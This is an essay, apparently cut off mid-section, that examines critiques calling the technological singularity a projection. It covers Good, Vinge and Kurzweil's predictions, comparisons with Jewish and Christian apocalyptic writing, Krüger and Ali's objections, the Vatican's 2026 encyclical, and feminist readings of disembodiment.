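# The singularity as a projection of human hopes, fears and gender bias: the critiques and the evidence for them

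## What singularity predictions say and what calling them a projection means

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Mathematicians, roboticists and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the late 1950s and the 1990s, and bestselling books have since brought it to a wide public. The singularity narrative is the larger story that has grown up around this prediction, about what the event means for humanity, whom it will save or destroy, and when. Many of its critics, among them scholars of religion, feminist theorists and media theorists, call this narrative a projection because they think it comes less from engineering than from old wishes and fears about salvation, punishment, escape from the body, and men creating life without women. But "singularity" covers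 several predictions and "projection" covers several accusations, so a critic and a believer can end up arguing about different things.

### The authors of the prediction

Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, described a mechanism. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine can design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow, which may lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good (1962) imagined the steps leading up to it. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more money to reach that of a baby, and then a little more to reach "the baby Newton". They then teach the machine how it is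 built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

The most widely quoted version of the prediction comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says human survival depends on building the machine early. They also usually omit his proviso that it will be the last invention we need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep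 it under control".

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the name "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He also wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers thought, hardware performance might level off early in the twenty-first century and nothing would ever "wake up".

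Vinge relied on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, for his hardware predictions. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain and extrapolated the growth in machine power. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years.

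Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and later a Google engineer, added dates to the extrapolation. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts the singularity for 2045, when he estimated that the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps that date, along with 2029 for human-level AI. It describes the singularity as a merger in which tiny robots will link the brain to computers in the cloud and multiply the brain's power millions of times.

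Later writers treated the singularity mainly as a danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded an institute to address it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. He thought superintelligence might follow fairly soon after, with outcomes ranging from extremely good to human extinction. Good had also come to see the danger. In a 1998 autobiographical fragment, quoted by the philosopher John Gray in *The human era is ending* (2023), Good suspected that the word "survival" in his old opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

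### Three ideas under one name

In a 2007 essay on the "schools" of singularity thought, Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people treat as one. The distinction matters because the ideas require different evidence and partly conflict.

The oldest argument is that technology improves at an ever-increasing rate, along a curve regular enough to extend. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, traces this argument, which predates the computer, to the American historian Henry Adams, who measured progress by the coal a society burns and arrived at 2025 as the critical date. Kurzweil mostly argues this way too. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extends the pattern to all computation, then to technology in general and even to biological evolution. Stephens objects that Kurzweil chooses the historical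 milestones himself, and that spacing them further apart towards the past gives him a good deal of leeway.

The singularity is also described as a horizon, meaning that nobody can foresee what minds greater than ours will do. Vinge's first published statement of the idea, a 1983 magazine piece reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, compares the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He meant it partly as a professional complaint, since science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate past "an opaque wall across the future". Even sympathisers questioned how unpredictable that future would be. On the mailing list of the Extropians, an early group of enthusiasts for human enhancement, Finney (1998) asked whether posthumans would really stand as far above us as we stand above insects. The list argued about Vinge's idea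 for two weeks.

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can design machines, and returns on that design work large enough to keep the loop going. It doesn't require progress to follow a smooth curve or the future to be unpredictable. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of something smarter than humans.

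The idea of accelerating progress is hard to reconcile with the idea of a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Anyone who reads the year 2045 off a chart and then describes daily life after it is claiming to foresee quite a lot. The mathematical metaphor also fits steady doubling poorly. A function has a singularity where it has no defined value, and the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* gives the example of 1/*x* at zero. A quantity that doubles every two years never reaches such a point, because it stays finite however large it grows. Kurzweil's date marks when the quantity reaches a size he considers transformative, and another forecaster could pick a different size on the same curve and get a different date.

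The technical case, as distinct from the narrative, is that AI able to do AI research could speed up its own improvement far past the human level. This argument draws on Good's loop and contains no promise about what people will get out of it.

The promises come largely from transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The best known is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Others are the end of disease and limitless material wealth. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, written when he was seventeen, assumes his correspondent already knows about the "materialist Utopia" and recommends intelligence enhancement as far more powerful. None of these promises follows from acceleration, a horizon or an explosion. Machines that outdo every human researcher could kill people or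 leave them as mortal as they are now.

Vinge separates the two more carefully than many of his readers do. He mentions immortality only when he asks what we would request if we could have "our most extravagant hopes", and he immediately raises a problem with it. A mind that stayed at the same capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, but one that kept growing might eventually feel nothing for the person it had been.

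### Projection, from Feuerbach to Freud

To project here means to attribute one's own wish, fear or trait to something outside oneself. The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach gave the idea its classic form in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841). He argued that the qualities believers give to God, such as wisdom, love, justice and power, are human qualities without the limits they have in any single person. Without these qualities, nothing would remain that anyone could worship or even describe. Feuerbach concluded that God is human nature seen as something outside us, and that believers think less of humanity because they mistakenly credit God with humanity's own qualities.

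Gray makes this kind of criticism of people who look forward to superhuman minds. He says they always imagine beings who are more knowing, and never funnier or more playful, so the superior species turns out to be "inflated versions of themselves". In the same 1998 fragment, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI*, Good similarly predicted that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

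Good's remark also shows a limit of the parallel with religion. Feuerbach concludes that once we take back the human qualities we gave to God, no separate God remains. But engineers do build machines, and a trait that people imagine in a future machine may turn up in a real one, because its makers put it there or because the machine learned it from human writing. Showing that people drew their picture of AI from themselves therefore doesn't show that the picture is wrong.

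Sigmund Freud was more careful about this step than many who borrow from him. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he calls a belief an illusion when a wish plays a prominent part in producing it, whether or not the belief is true. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to the Indies was an illusion because he wished it to be true. Aristotle was simply mistaken in thinking that vermin develop out of dung, since no wish of his was involved. An illusion may even come true. A poor girl may believe that a prince will marry her, and this has occasionally happened. Freud's other example is the alchemists, who longed to turn metals into gold, which the chemistry of the 1920s no longer ruled out.

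Freud thought religious doctrines were illusions, but he said his inquiry did not judge whether they were true. He did find it striking that they are exactly what we would wish them to be. A critic who calls the singularity an illusion in Freud's sense has not yet made a claim about whether it will happen. The label also fits an author who expects to live to see the end of ageing better than it fits Bostrom, who thinks we may all die. To apply it to Bostrom, the critic has to assume something more, perhaps a hidden wish for punishment or importance, and provide evidence for that too.

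### "The Rapture for nerds"

The best-known form of the criticism is a joke that calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Protestants believe that in the Rapture Christ will take the faithful bodily up to heaven and leave everyone else to the troubles of the last days. The earliest traceable use of the phrase is in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* notes, a character uses it to describe the event. Shalizi used the phrase in the title of a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

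MacLeod probably did not invent the phrase. Cory Doctorow and the novelist Charles Stross later called a joint novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, "a title we nicked off of Ken McLeod", according to Doctorow's page *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*. But in the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross said that MacLeod had picked the phrase up elsewhere, though Stross could not recall where. The mockery is older than MacLeod's use of the phrase, since in 1994 a science-fiction magazine was already describing talk of the singularity as the symptom of an illness. Some of the mockery came from insiders. Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians themselves spoke jokingly of "the technorapture".

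The character who says the phrase in MacLeod's novel is an enemy of the posthumans, and they exist in her world. Her use of it doesn't settle whether the event will happen, though people now use the phrase as if it did.

### Four claims a critic may make

Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that "our mortality will be in our own hands." A critic who calls this prediction a projection may be making any of four claims.

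One claim is that Kurzweil's sentence resembles a religious promise, in this case victory over death. The evidence for this is textual. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has compared such predictions with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, calls transhumanism a secular survival of Christian ideology and states that he is not assessing whether its predictions are feasible. Some defenders accept the resemblance. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, describes the movement in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* as a modern expression of ancient aspirations that people once voiced only through religion, magic and spiritual practice. Differences matter too. Kurzweil goes on to say that living as long as we want is not quite the same as living forever.

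A claim about motive tries to explain why someone holds a belief, for example that Kurzweil believes in the singularity because he is afraid to die. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* makes this charge against believers in general when it asks readers to bear in mind how long people "have yearned to transcend death". Establishing a motive requires evidence about the people, not just similarities between texts, and biographical evidence is hard to interpret. For example, there are two accounts of what led Good to write his 1965 paper, and both may be right. Barrat links it to the Second World War, in which computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat. Good said in a 1996 interview that he wrote it after studying artificial neural networks, one of which IBM had asked him to evaluate in 1960.

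The function of a prediction depends on who benefits from it. Kurzweil has co-written health guides for readers who hope to survive until the technology arrives, and his prediction helps to sell them whether or not he believes it, though every sign suggests he does. Stephens writes that the singularity often functions as "a projection of Late Capital", which ties the idea to an economic system rather than to anyone's private fears.

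Finally, the critic may mean that the sentence is false, and people will not gain control over death. Only evidence from biology and computing bears on that claim. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* made this kind of argument when it called the singularity nothing more than the rapture for nerds because "more than 60 years of AI research" pointed against smart machines. Progress in AI has since made that evidence out of date. Kurzweil's sentence could still be false, for instance if even the best research cannot stop ageing, but that would not affect the technical case.

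A critic can accept some of these claims and reject others. Gray finds the echoes of religion in the debate "unmistakable" and calls the idea of a single godlike intelligence "a relic of monotheism", but in the same essay he writes that there is little doubt AI threatens humankind.

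## Comparisons with religious writing about the end of the world

Gray hears echoes of religion in talk of superhuman machines. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) looks for their source in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, which foretells the end of a corrupt world and the arrival of a perfect one. Its writers felt alienated in the world as it was, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected human beings to receive purified bodies in order to live there. Geraci finds the same three features in popular books about robotics and AI, and he calls their outlook Apocalyptic AI.

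### Moravec beside the Book of Enoch

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) draws his ancient examples from works such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. His modern examples come mainly from two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

Alienation is the easiest feature to trace in both kinds of writing. In 1 Enoch, a Jewish work from the period of Greek and Roman rule, the righteous complain that they "hoped to be the head and have become the tail". They have worked hard for nothing, and the wicked have devoured what they had. Geraci quotes the passage in an extract from a later book, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, as an example of how political and economic defeat can produce apocalyptic hope. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect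 of a person's death. He and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and get only a few decades in which to think. Both the ancient and the modern writers believe the world is ruled by something that ought not to rule it, and they expect its defeat soon.

Both passages describe something badly wrong that will soon be put right. The speakers in 1 Enoch are protesting against injustice and know who is responsible, while Moravec is protesting against biology, which is not an injustice. A doctor could share his complaint without expecting a new heaven. Geraci accepts that a gloomy view of the present is not enough to make someone apocalyptic, so his case depends on finding all three features together.

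1 Enoch promises that the first heaven will pass away and a new one appear, and Moravec similarly predicts that robots will spread through the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add a more specific parallel. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the coming of the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's account, machines first keep humanity in a "comfortable tribalism", and only later do minds leave biology behind. This two-stage sequence is better evidence than the general likeness, because many people want a better world, but few would independently expect it to come first as an earthly paradise and then as something beyond the earth.

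The parallel is weakest on the subject of the body. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise with imperishable bodies. Kurzweil writes that we "don't always need real bodies" because a virtual one will do in a virtual environment. Geraci himself points out that most apocalyptic believers objected to the bodies of sinful humanity, not to having bodies. Both hopes reflect dissatisfaction with the human body, but an engineer who hopes to do without one is arguably closer to Plato, who thought the soul was better off without the body.

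Geraci's choice of books also limits what the comparison can show. He mainly describes Moravec and Kurzweil, and some of the other authors he cites in support fit the pattern only partly. The British roboticist Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Good's intelligence explosion involves no uploading or resurrection, and Bostrom's warning includes no promise of a purified body.

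Geraci claims more than a resemblance to religious writing. He writes that pervasive Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs produced the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds. He also says that religious themes give the books cultural authority and influence which research gets funded. He does not judge whether the predictions are accurate, and says his point about influence holds either way.

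Some later writers have extended the scheme to cover fear as well as hope. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, compares the dread of superintelligent AI with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose attack comes before the messianic age in Jewish thought. It also quotes Isaiah's vision of paradise, in which the wolf lives with the lamb. A scheme that can draw on texts about both catastrophe and paradise will fit almost any prediction of great change, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

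### Older histories of technological salvation

The historian David Noble tried to trace the history between the two periods that Geraci compares. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argues that Western technology has been a religious project for about a thousand years. Early Christians mostly thought the crafts had nothing to do with salvation. In the ninth century, the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena held that the "mechanical arts" could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost in the Fall. Three centuries later, the Italian abbot Joachim of Fiore taught that history was moving towards a final age on earth, and useful work became a way to prepare for it. Noble follows this hope through Columbus and Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI. In an appendix, he adds that this religious project was for men.

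Noble's method has an advantage over comparing texts, because he can often show that one person had read another's work and shared his aims. His evidence is strongest for people like Columbus and Bacon, who said they were doing God's work. It is weaker for twentieth-century AI researchers, many of whom were atheists. People can also inherit a project without inheriting the reasons for it. Johannes Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion to understand God's design, and astronomers who do not believe in God still use those laws.

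In *Science as Salvation* (1992), the philosopher Mary Midgley examined scientists who prophesy that intelligence will spread through the universe and perhaps last for ever, among them the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. She objected that these writers passed off a dream of limitless human power as a finding of science, and so did not scrutinise it as they would have scrutinised a religion. She did not object to faith or myth as such, because she thought people need some large picture in which to place the facts they learn. Her criticism is about how the writers reached their conclusions, and readers can check it book by book. It applies to Kurzweil when he moves from transistor counts to the universe "waking up", but not to the counts themselves.

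Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, argues that transhumanism adopts religious themes and treats technology as a means of salvation. She credits the biologist Julian Huxley with coining the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and notes that he had published *Religion without Revelation* thirty years earlier. In her view, the part of the movement that wants better medicine, longer lives and sharper minds in the present is straightforwardly secular, and the religious themes belong to the part that looks forward to immortality in computers.

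But she also calls the whole movement a functioning religion, because it has leaders, authoritative texts, a moral vision and a story about where history is going. She admits that this depends on how one defines religion. Her definition is broad enough to include Soviet communism, which had all four features and which she herself compares with transhumanism. If both count as religions, the label describes how people organise their hopes but gives little indication of whether those hopes are sensible. Most transhumanists reject the label and describe their outlook as an extension of secular humanism.

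Religious language does not always indicate a hidden faith. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used it deliberately as a warning. He called his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, after the clay creature that sacred words bring to life in Jewish legend. According to Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, Wiener thought the modern counterpart of the sin of sorcery would be using automation for private profit or unleashing nuclear war.

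### Robots in Japan and India

If Jewish and Christian beliefs shaped the Western story about machines, people in countries with other religions should tell different stories. Geraci used Japan to test this. In Shinto, sacred power, or *kami*, may be present in manufactured things as well as in rocks and rivers. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928, when the biologist Makoto Nishimura exhibited a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist sculpture, some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori later wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci warns against reading too much into Mori's remark, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori has said we cannot be sure that a robot will ever be conscious.

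In this tradition, people welcome robots into the world as it is and don't need to escape their bodies to join them. Tirosh-Samuelson also reads Geraci's work on Japan this way, and notes that Japanese engineers have been happy to give robots human form. This is what Geraci's theory predicts. But Japan and the United States also differ in their industrial history, labour shortages and comic books, any of which might explain Japan's friendlier attitude to robots. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of religion from the effects of these other differences.

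Geraci's *Temples of Modernity* (2018), a study of science in southern India, describes Hindu icons and rituals in elite laboratories and also finds transhumanist ideas beginning to circulate there. If Indian engineers can pick up these ideas from books and conferences, a Christian upbringing is not necessary for finding them attractive. The ideas may still have begun in a Christian culture. Comparing countries gives more evidence about where the ideas began than about why people now believe them.

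### Progress, the frontier and race

Oliver Krüger, a Swiss-based scholar of religion, accepts that the singularity draws partly on the Christian end of days but finds other sources at least as important. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, traces the claim that progress obeys a law, and that it speeds up, to the Enlightenment. French writers such as Fontenelle and the Abbé de Saint-Pierre taught that each generation builds on the knowledge and mistakes of the one before. Edward Gibbon described human progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity", much like Kurzweil's curve. Krüger thinks the promise of acceleration appealed to people then for the same reason it does now, because they could expect benefits within their own lifetimes and a share in them if they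 devoted themselves to the cause.

Krüger's other source is the American frontier. Puritan settlers saw it as the line between a moral world and a wilderness. When the land ran out, Americans applied the idea to science, most famously in Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, and then to space. Krüger sees Vinge's wall across the future as another frontier that machines will cross, perhaps taking us with them.

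Krüger's history shows that some of Kurzweil's intellectual predecessors were hostile to the church, which makes it harder to call Kurzweil's curve of technological progress a disguised religious prophecy. Krüger also draws a conclusion that his evidence does not support. He says he is not assessing whether the singularity is technically feasible, but then writes that it "proves to be a cultural rather than a technological idea". It could be both, since people had imagined flying machines long before the first aeroplane flew in 1903.

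Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at the Open University, makes a different objection to Geraci in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He says that Geraci looks at religion but leaves out race, although the two developed together in European history. Ali asks whom Geraci includes in "our" when he writes of "our traditionally religious concerns". He also asks how anyone can discuss the wish for a purified body without mentioning skin, when Europeans spent centuries using skin to decide who was fully human.

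Ali supports this with details from Noble's history that Geraci passed over. Geraci refers to technology as a weapon against the Antichrist but never says who the Antichrist was supposed to be. Joachim of Fiore gave that role to Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the Crusaders. Columbus held views like Joachim's and hoped to see Jerusalem taken back. The enemies of the new world these men looked forward to were often Muslims.

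Ali then turns to the present. He uses "white crisis" to mean the anxiety that white people feel when others contest their dominance, and he suggests that talk of AI as a threat to human existence may be a strategy for preserving that dominance, though he allows that the strategy may be merely rhetorical. His evidence is that the community around Apocalyptic AI is overwhelmingly white, male and Western. That may well explain which dangers the community notices first, but it doesn't show that fear of AI keeps white people in power. To test that claim, one would want to know, for example, whether policies adopted in the name of that fear have shifted resources or authority towards white people.

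Geraci did not defend himself against the critique, which he and Robinson called powerful. They said it showed how vital critical race theory is to their field. In a later article, *Religion among Robots*, Geraci writes that the study of religion arose as a tool of empire.

### Löwith, Blumenberg and what a likeness can prove

These histories are part of an older debate about progress in general. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern belief in progress is Christian hope without God. He worked backwards from the nineteenth century, through Marx, Hegel and Voltaire, to Joachim, Augustine and the Bible. The ancient Greeks, he said, did not expect history as a whole to lead anywhere, but Jews and Christians did, because they believed God was directing it towards a goal. Löwith thought modern philosophers had no good reason to keep believing in that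 goal once they had removed God from their account of history. If he was right, the singularity is a late example of the same hope, and we should expect it to resemble Revelation.

Hans Blumenberg answered Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularisation" had once been a legal word for the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg said that Löwith's use of it still carried an accusation of theft. He argued that anyone making the accusation should be able to identify the stolen goods, show that the church owned them first, and explain how they changed hands. He thought nobody had done this for progress, and he traced the idea instead to astronomy, where observations collected over centuries reveal what no single observer could live to see, and to the seventeenth-century argument over whether modern writers could surpass the Greeks and Romans. He also argued that the end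 of the world, as the Bible describes it, breaks into history from outside, whereas progress extends something already under way.

Blumenberg did not deny that the idea of progress came to resemble Christian teaching about the end of the world. When Christian answers lost their authority, people still asked the old questions, including what history as a whole is for, and they expected the new idea to answer them. He called this "reoccupation". People used what had been a modest theory about accumulating knowledge to make larger promises than it could support.

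Blumenberg's tests are useful because they give different results for different parts of the singularity narrative. The extrapolation from Moore's law extends a process already under way, which is how Blumenberg describes progress. Good's intelligence explosion would be abrupt, but a machine built by people would cause it. Good reached the idea by reasoning about design, and nobody has shown that he took it from scripture. Vinge's horizon is closer to an event that breaks into history, although human beings still bring it about.

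Critics can trace Kurzweil's belief that intelligence will fill the universe and wake it up to a religious source. The belief answers the question of what the cosmos is for, which engineers do not normally need to ask. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin taught that evolution was heading for an Omega Point at which all life would converge in God. Barrow and Tipler drew on Teilhard and identified the final state of the universe with his Omega Point. Krüger finds that Kurzweil then adopted Tipler's account of a colonised universe that ends in the realisation of God. Russian transhumanism also has a religious source in the Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted to raise the dead by scientific means. According to Tirosh-Samuelson, Fedorov inspired leading figures in Russian space exploration, and the Russian Transhumanist Association took up his view in its 2003 declaration.

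Similarities between singularity writing and religious writing are much weaker evidence of influence when there is no known route by which the idea passed from one to the other. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly. Krüger, following the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, compares this with a passage by Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God dwells was too bright for him to look into. But anyone who has seen the sun could think of the comparison without borrowing it from religious writing. La Rochefoucauld, a worldly French duke, said in the seventeenth century that neither the sun nor death can be looked at steadily.

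The historical record does not fully support either side. Joseph Priestley, the chemist who isolated oxygen, was also a minister and regarded scientific progress as part of God's plan. People like him belonged to both the scientific and religious traditions, so they had no need to steal ideas from either. A historian who finds the influence of both Gibbon and the Book of Revelation in Kurzweil's work need not decide which is the true source, because Priestley's generation had already combined the two traditions.

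### The Vatican's objection

Christian theologians also notice the likeness, but they object to it for a different reason. In May 2026 the Catholic Church published *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or letter of papal teaching, on humanity and AI. It discusses AI as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and treats transhumanism and posthumanism separately, as "underlying narratives", under the heading "What must not be lost". The next part concerns human limits, the heart and the grandeur of the person, and is followed by 'The authentic "more than human": grace and Christian humanism'. For Leo, then, the authentic way to become more than human is through grace, which in Catholic teaching is a gift from God that nobody can manufacture, and the wish itself is not the error. The chapter closes with "Two cities and two loves", a reference to Augustine, who divided humanity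 into those who love themselves to the point of despising God and those who love God to the point of despising themselves.

At the encyclical's presentation, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) said that the hyper-technological view of the world replaces faith with total trust in technology, and hope with hope for a new product. He said he was grateful for what new technology does in medicine, but he objected to the "mystique" in transhumanism that makes overcoming every limit the ultimate ideal. He said the encyclical answers this mystique in paragraphs 118 to 121. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), published two months before the encyclical, had opposed transhumanism with an account of identity that starts "from the body given".

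A secular critic cannot simply borrow the pope's argument that transhumanism offers the wrong salvation, because it presupposes that there is a right one. A magazine that calls the singularity the Rapture for nerds sees the same resemblance to religion but objects on almost entirely different grounds, since it expects readers to think less of the prediction because it sounds religious.

### Replies from believers, and the differences that matter

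In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responds to the technology writer George Gilder, who had described Kurzweil's views as a substitute for people who have lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil concedes that there are at least apparent similarities to religion. But he says he began studying technology trends to time his inventions, not to find a replacement for religion, because a product that arrives before its components are cheap enough will fail.

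Kurzweil's answer explains his motive, and it is plausible for an inventor. It does not dispute the resemblance to religious writing, which he cannot deny because he has elsewhere called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. His interest could also have begun with the price of components and become spiritual over the years.

Others reject the comparison. Steven Kaas titled a blog post "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". In the principles he drew up for supporters of the singularity around 2000, Yudkowsky insisted on a sharp distinction between the singularity and religious ideas, though in the same document he held out the prospect of "the true Utopia" and life without end. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mostly avoids the word "singularity", partly because of its almost millenarian associations.

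Critics and defenders can both point to differences between the singularity and the Rapture, but these bear on different questions. Krüger notes that salvation in the Jewish and Christian traditions depends on God's judgement of how a person has lived, while the writers he studies offer immortality to everybody alive. This counts against the claim that the singularity satisfies a wish to see unbelievers punished, because nobody is punished in these books. Krüger also notes that Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas Vinge says that nothing after the singularity can be known. This weakens the comparison between Vinge and Revelation, but it has no bearing on whether Vinge is right about the singularity.

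The cause of the event matters more. Believers hold that God will bring about the Rapture at a time of his choosing, and that people cannot hasten or prevent it. The singularity would result from human work, which people could do badly or stop. Kurzweil blurs this difference by treating the singularity as more or less inevitable. Geraci observes that evolution then takes the role that God has in the older texts. The difference is plain, however, in writers who want to prevent a catastrophe, because they think research can reduce the risk.

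For judging whether the singularity will happen, the most relevant difference from religious prophecy is the kind of evidence that could change a believer's mind. A forecast based on hardware trends should change when the measurements do. Krüger reports that Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky grew more cautious as they aged and came to expect superhuman AI no earlier than 2050. Vinge said in advance what would count against his forecast, including hardware that stopped improving. Religious groups also revise their dates, usually after the day has passed, so whether a revision shows reasoning from evidence depends on what prompted it.

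## Feminist readings of the body, birth and care

Noble thought the religion of technology was for men. Feminist critics had been saying much the same about robots and mind uploading since the 1980s. An early and unusually blunt version of this criticism appeared in a review of a magazine.

### "Is the body obsolete?"

Whole Earth Review (1989), a Californian quarterly with roots in the counterculture, devoted much of its summer issue to whether the human body was obsolete. Moravec wrote an article on how humans are evolving into robots, and seventeen people answered the question in a forum. They included Minsky, the novelists William Burroughs and Kathy Acker, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the pagan activist Starhawk and two actresses from pornographic films.

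In *Technological Disembodiments*, Steinhart (1990) reported that the contributors had split largely by sex. The women admired the body, and most of the men thought it flawed. He said the men who called the body obsolete wanted to abandon it for machines, the earth for outer space, and women for asexual reproduction. He traced uploading, then called downloading, to a male fantasy much older than computers, "being able to give birth to oneself without involving women at all". He attributed this fantasy to womb envy and a nearly psychotic narcissism. The psychoanalyst Karen Horney described womb envy, men's envy of women's ability to bear children, in 1926 in answer to Freud's claim that girls envy boys.

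The split between the women and the men is less clear than it sounds. Nine women and eight men wrote for the forum, and Steinhart himself names two of the men as exceptions. Michael Blumlein, a physician, thought that separating mind from body could make people ill. Yaakov Garb asked who holds such fantasies and why society pays for them. Elsewhere in the issue, Morris Berman wrote about living in your body and Don Hanlon Johnson about bodies as cultural creations, and neither subject sounds like contempt for the body. The editors also chose the contributors. Several of the men worked on robots or nanotechnology, and several of the women were known for writing about ecology, sex or religion. The split might have looked different if the editors had invited female roboticists and male dancers.

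The passages Steinhart quotes suggest a simpler motive than womb envy, the wish not to die. Burroughs compares human beings to the dinosaurs, which died out, and Steinhart comments that "death is the argument against the body". Women die too, so womb envy isn't needed to explain this wish. Minsky said that the commandment not to kill is senseless if one thinks about competition between species, and that downloading would just let evolution proceed. The remark is chilling, but it is about the human species. Steinhart connects it to women through *The Terminator*, a film in which a robot tries to kill a woman because of the child she will bear.

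An article by the performance artist Stelarc in the same issue better supports the charge about reproduction. In *Prosthetics, Robotics and Remote Existence*, Stelarc (1990) writes that the task is no longer to perpetuate the species by reproduction but to improve the individual by redesign, and that the connection between human and machine now matters more than sex between men and women. Replacing reproduction with redesign would make fathers as unnecessary as mothers, though.

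The reviewer seems to have warmed to the idea later. He signed the review from the philosophy department at Stony Brook. According to Closer To Truth's *Eric Steinhart*, a philosopher of that name at William Paterson University took his doctorate at Stony Brook and has written on Nietzsche, whom the review invokes. They are very probably the same man. Steinhart's *Digital Afterlives* describes digital theories of resurrection and reincarnation as consistent with our best sciences. A change of mind doesn't make the review wrong, but womb envy would be an odd explanation for the later work, and anyone who disagrees with that work will have to answer its arguments.

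### Mind over body, men over women

Steinhart's review treats as one several arguments that other feminist writers have made separately. One argument begins with the many Western philosophers, from Plato onwards, who ranked the mind above the body. Many also associated men more with the mind and women more with the body. People who look forward to uploading suppose that a person is essentially a mind and can leave the body behind, so on this argument they repeat, knowingly or not, a ranking that helped to keep women subordinate.

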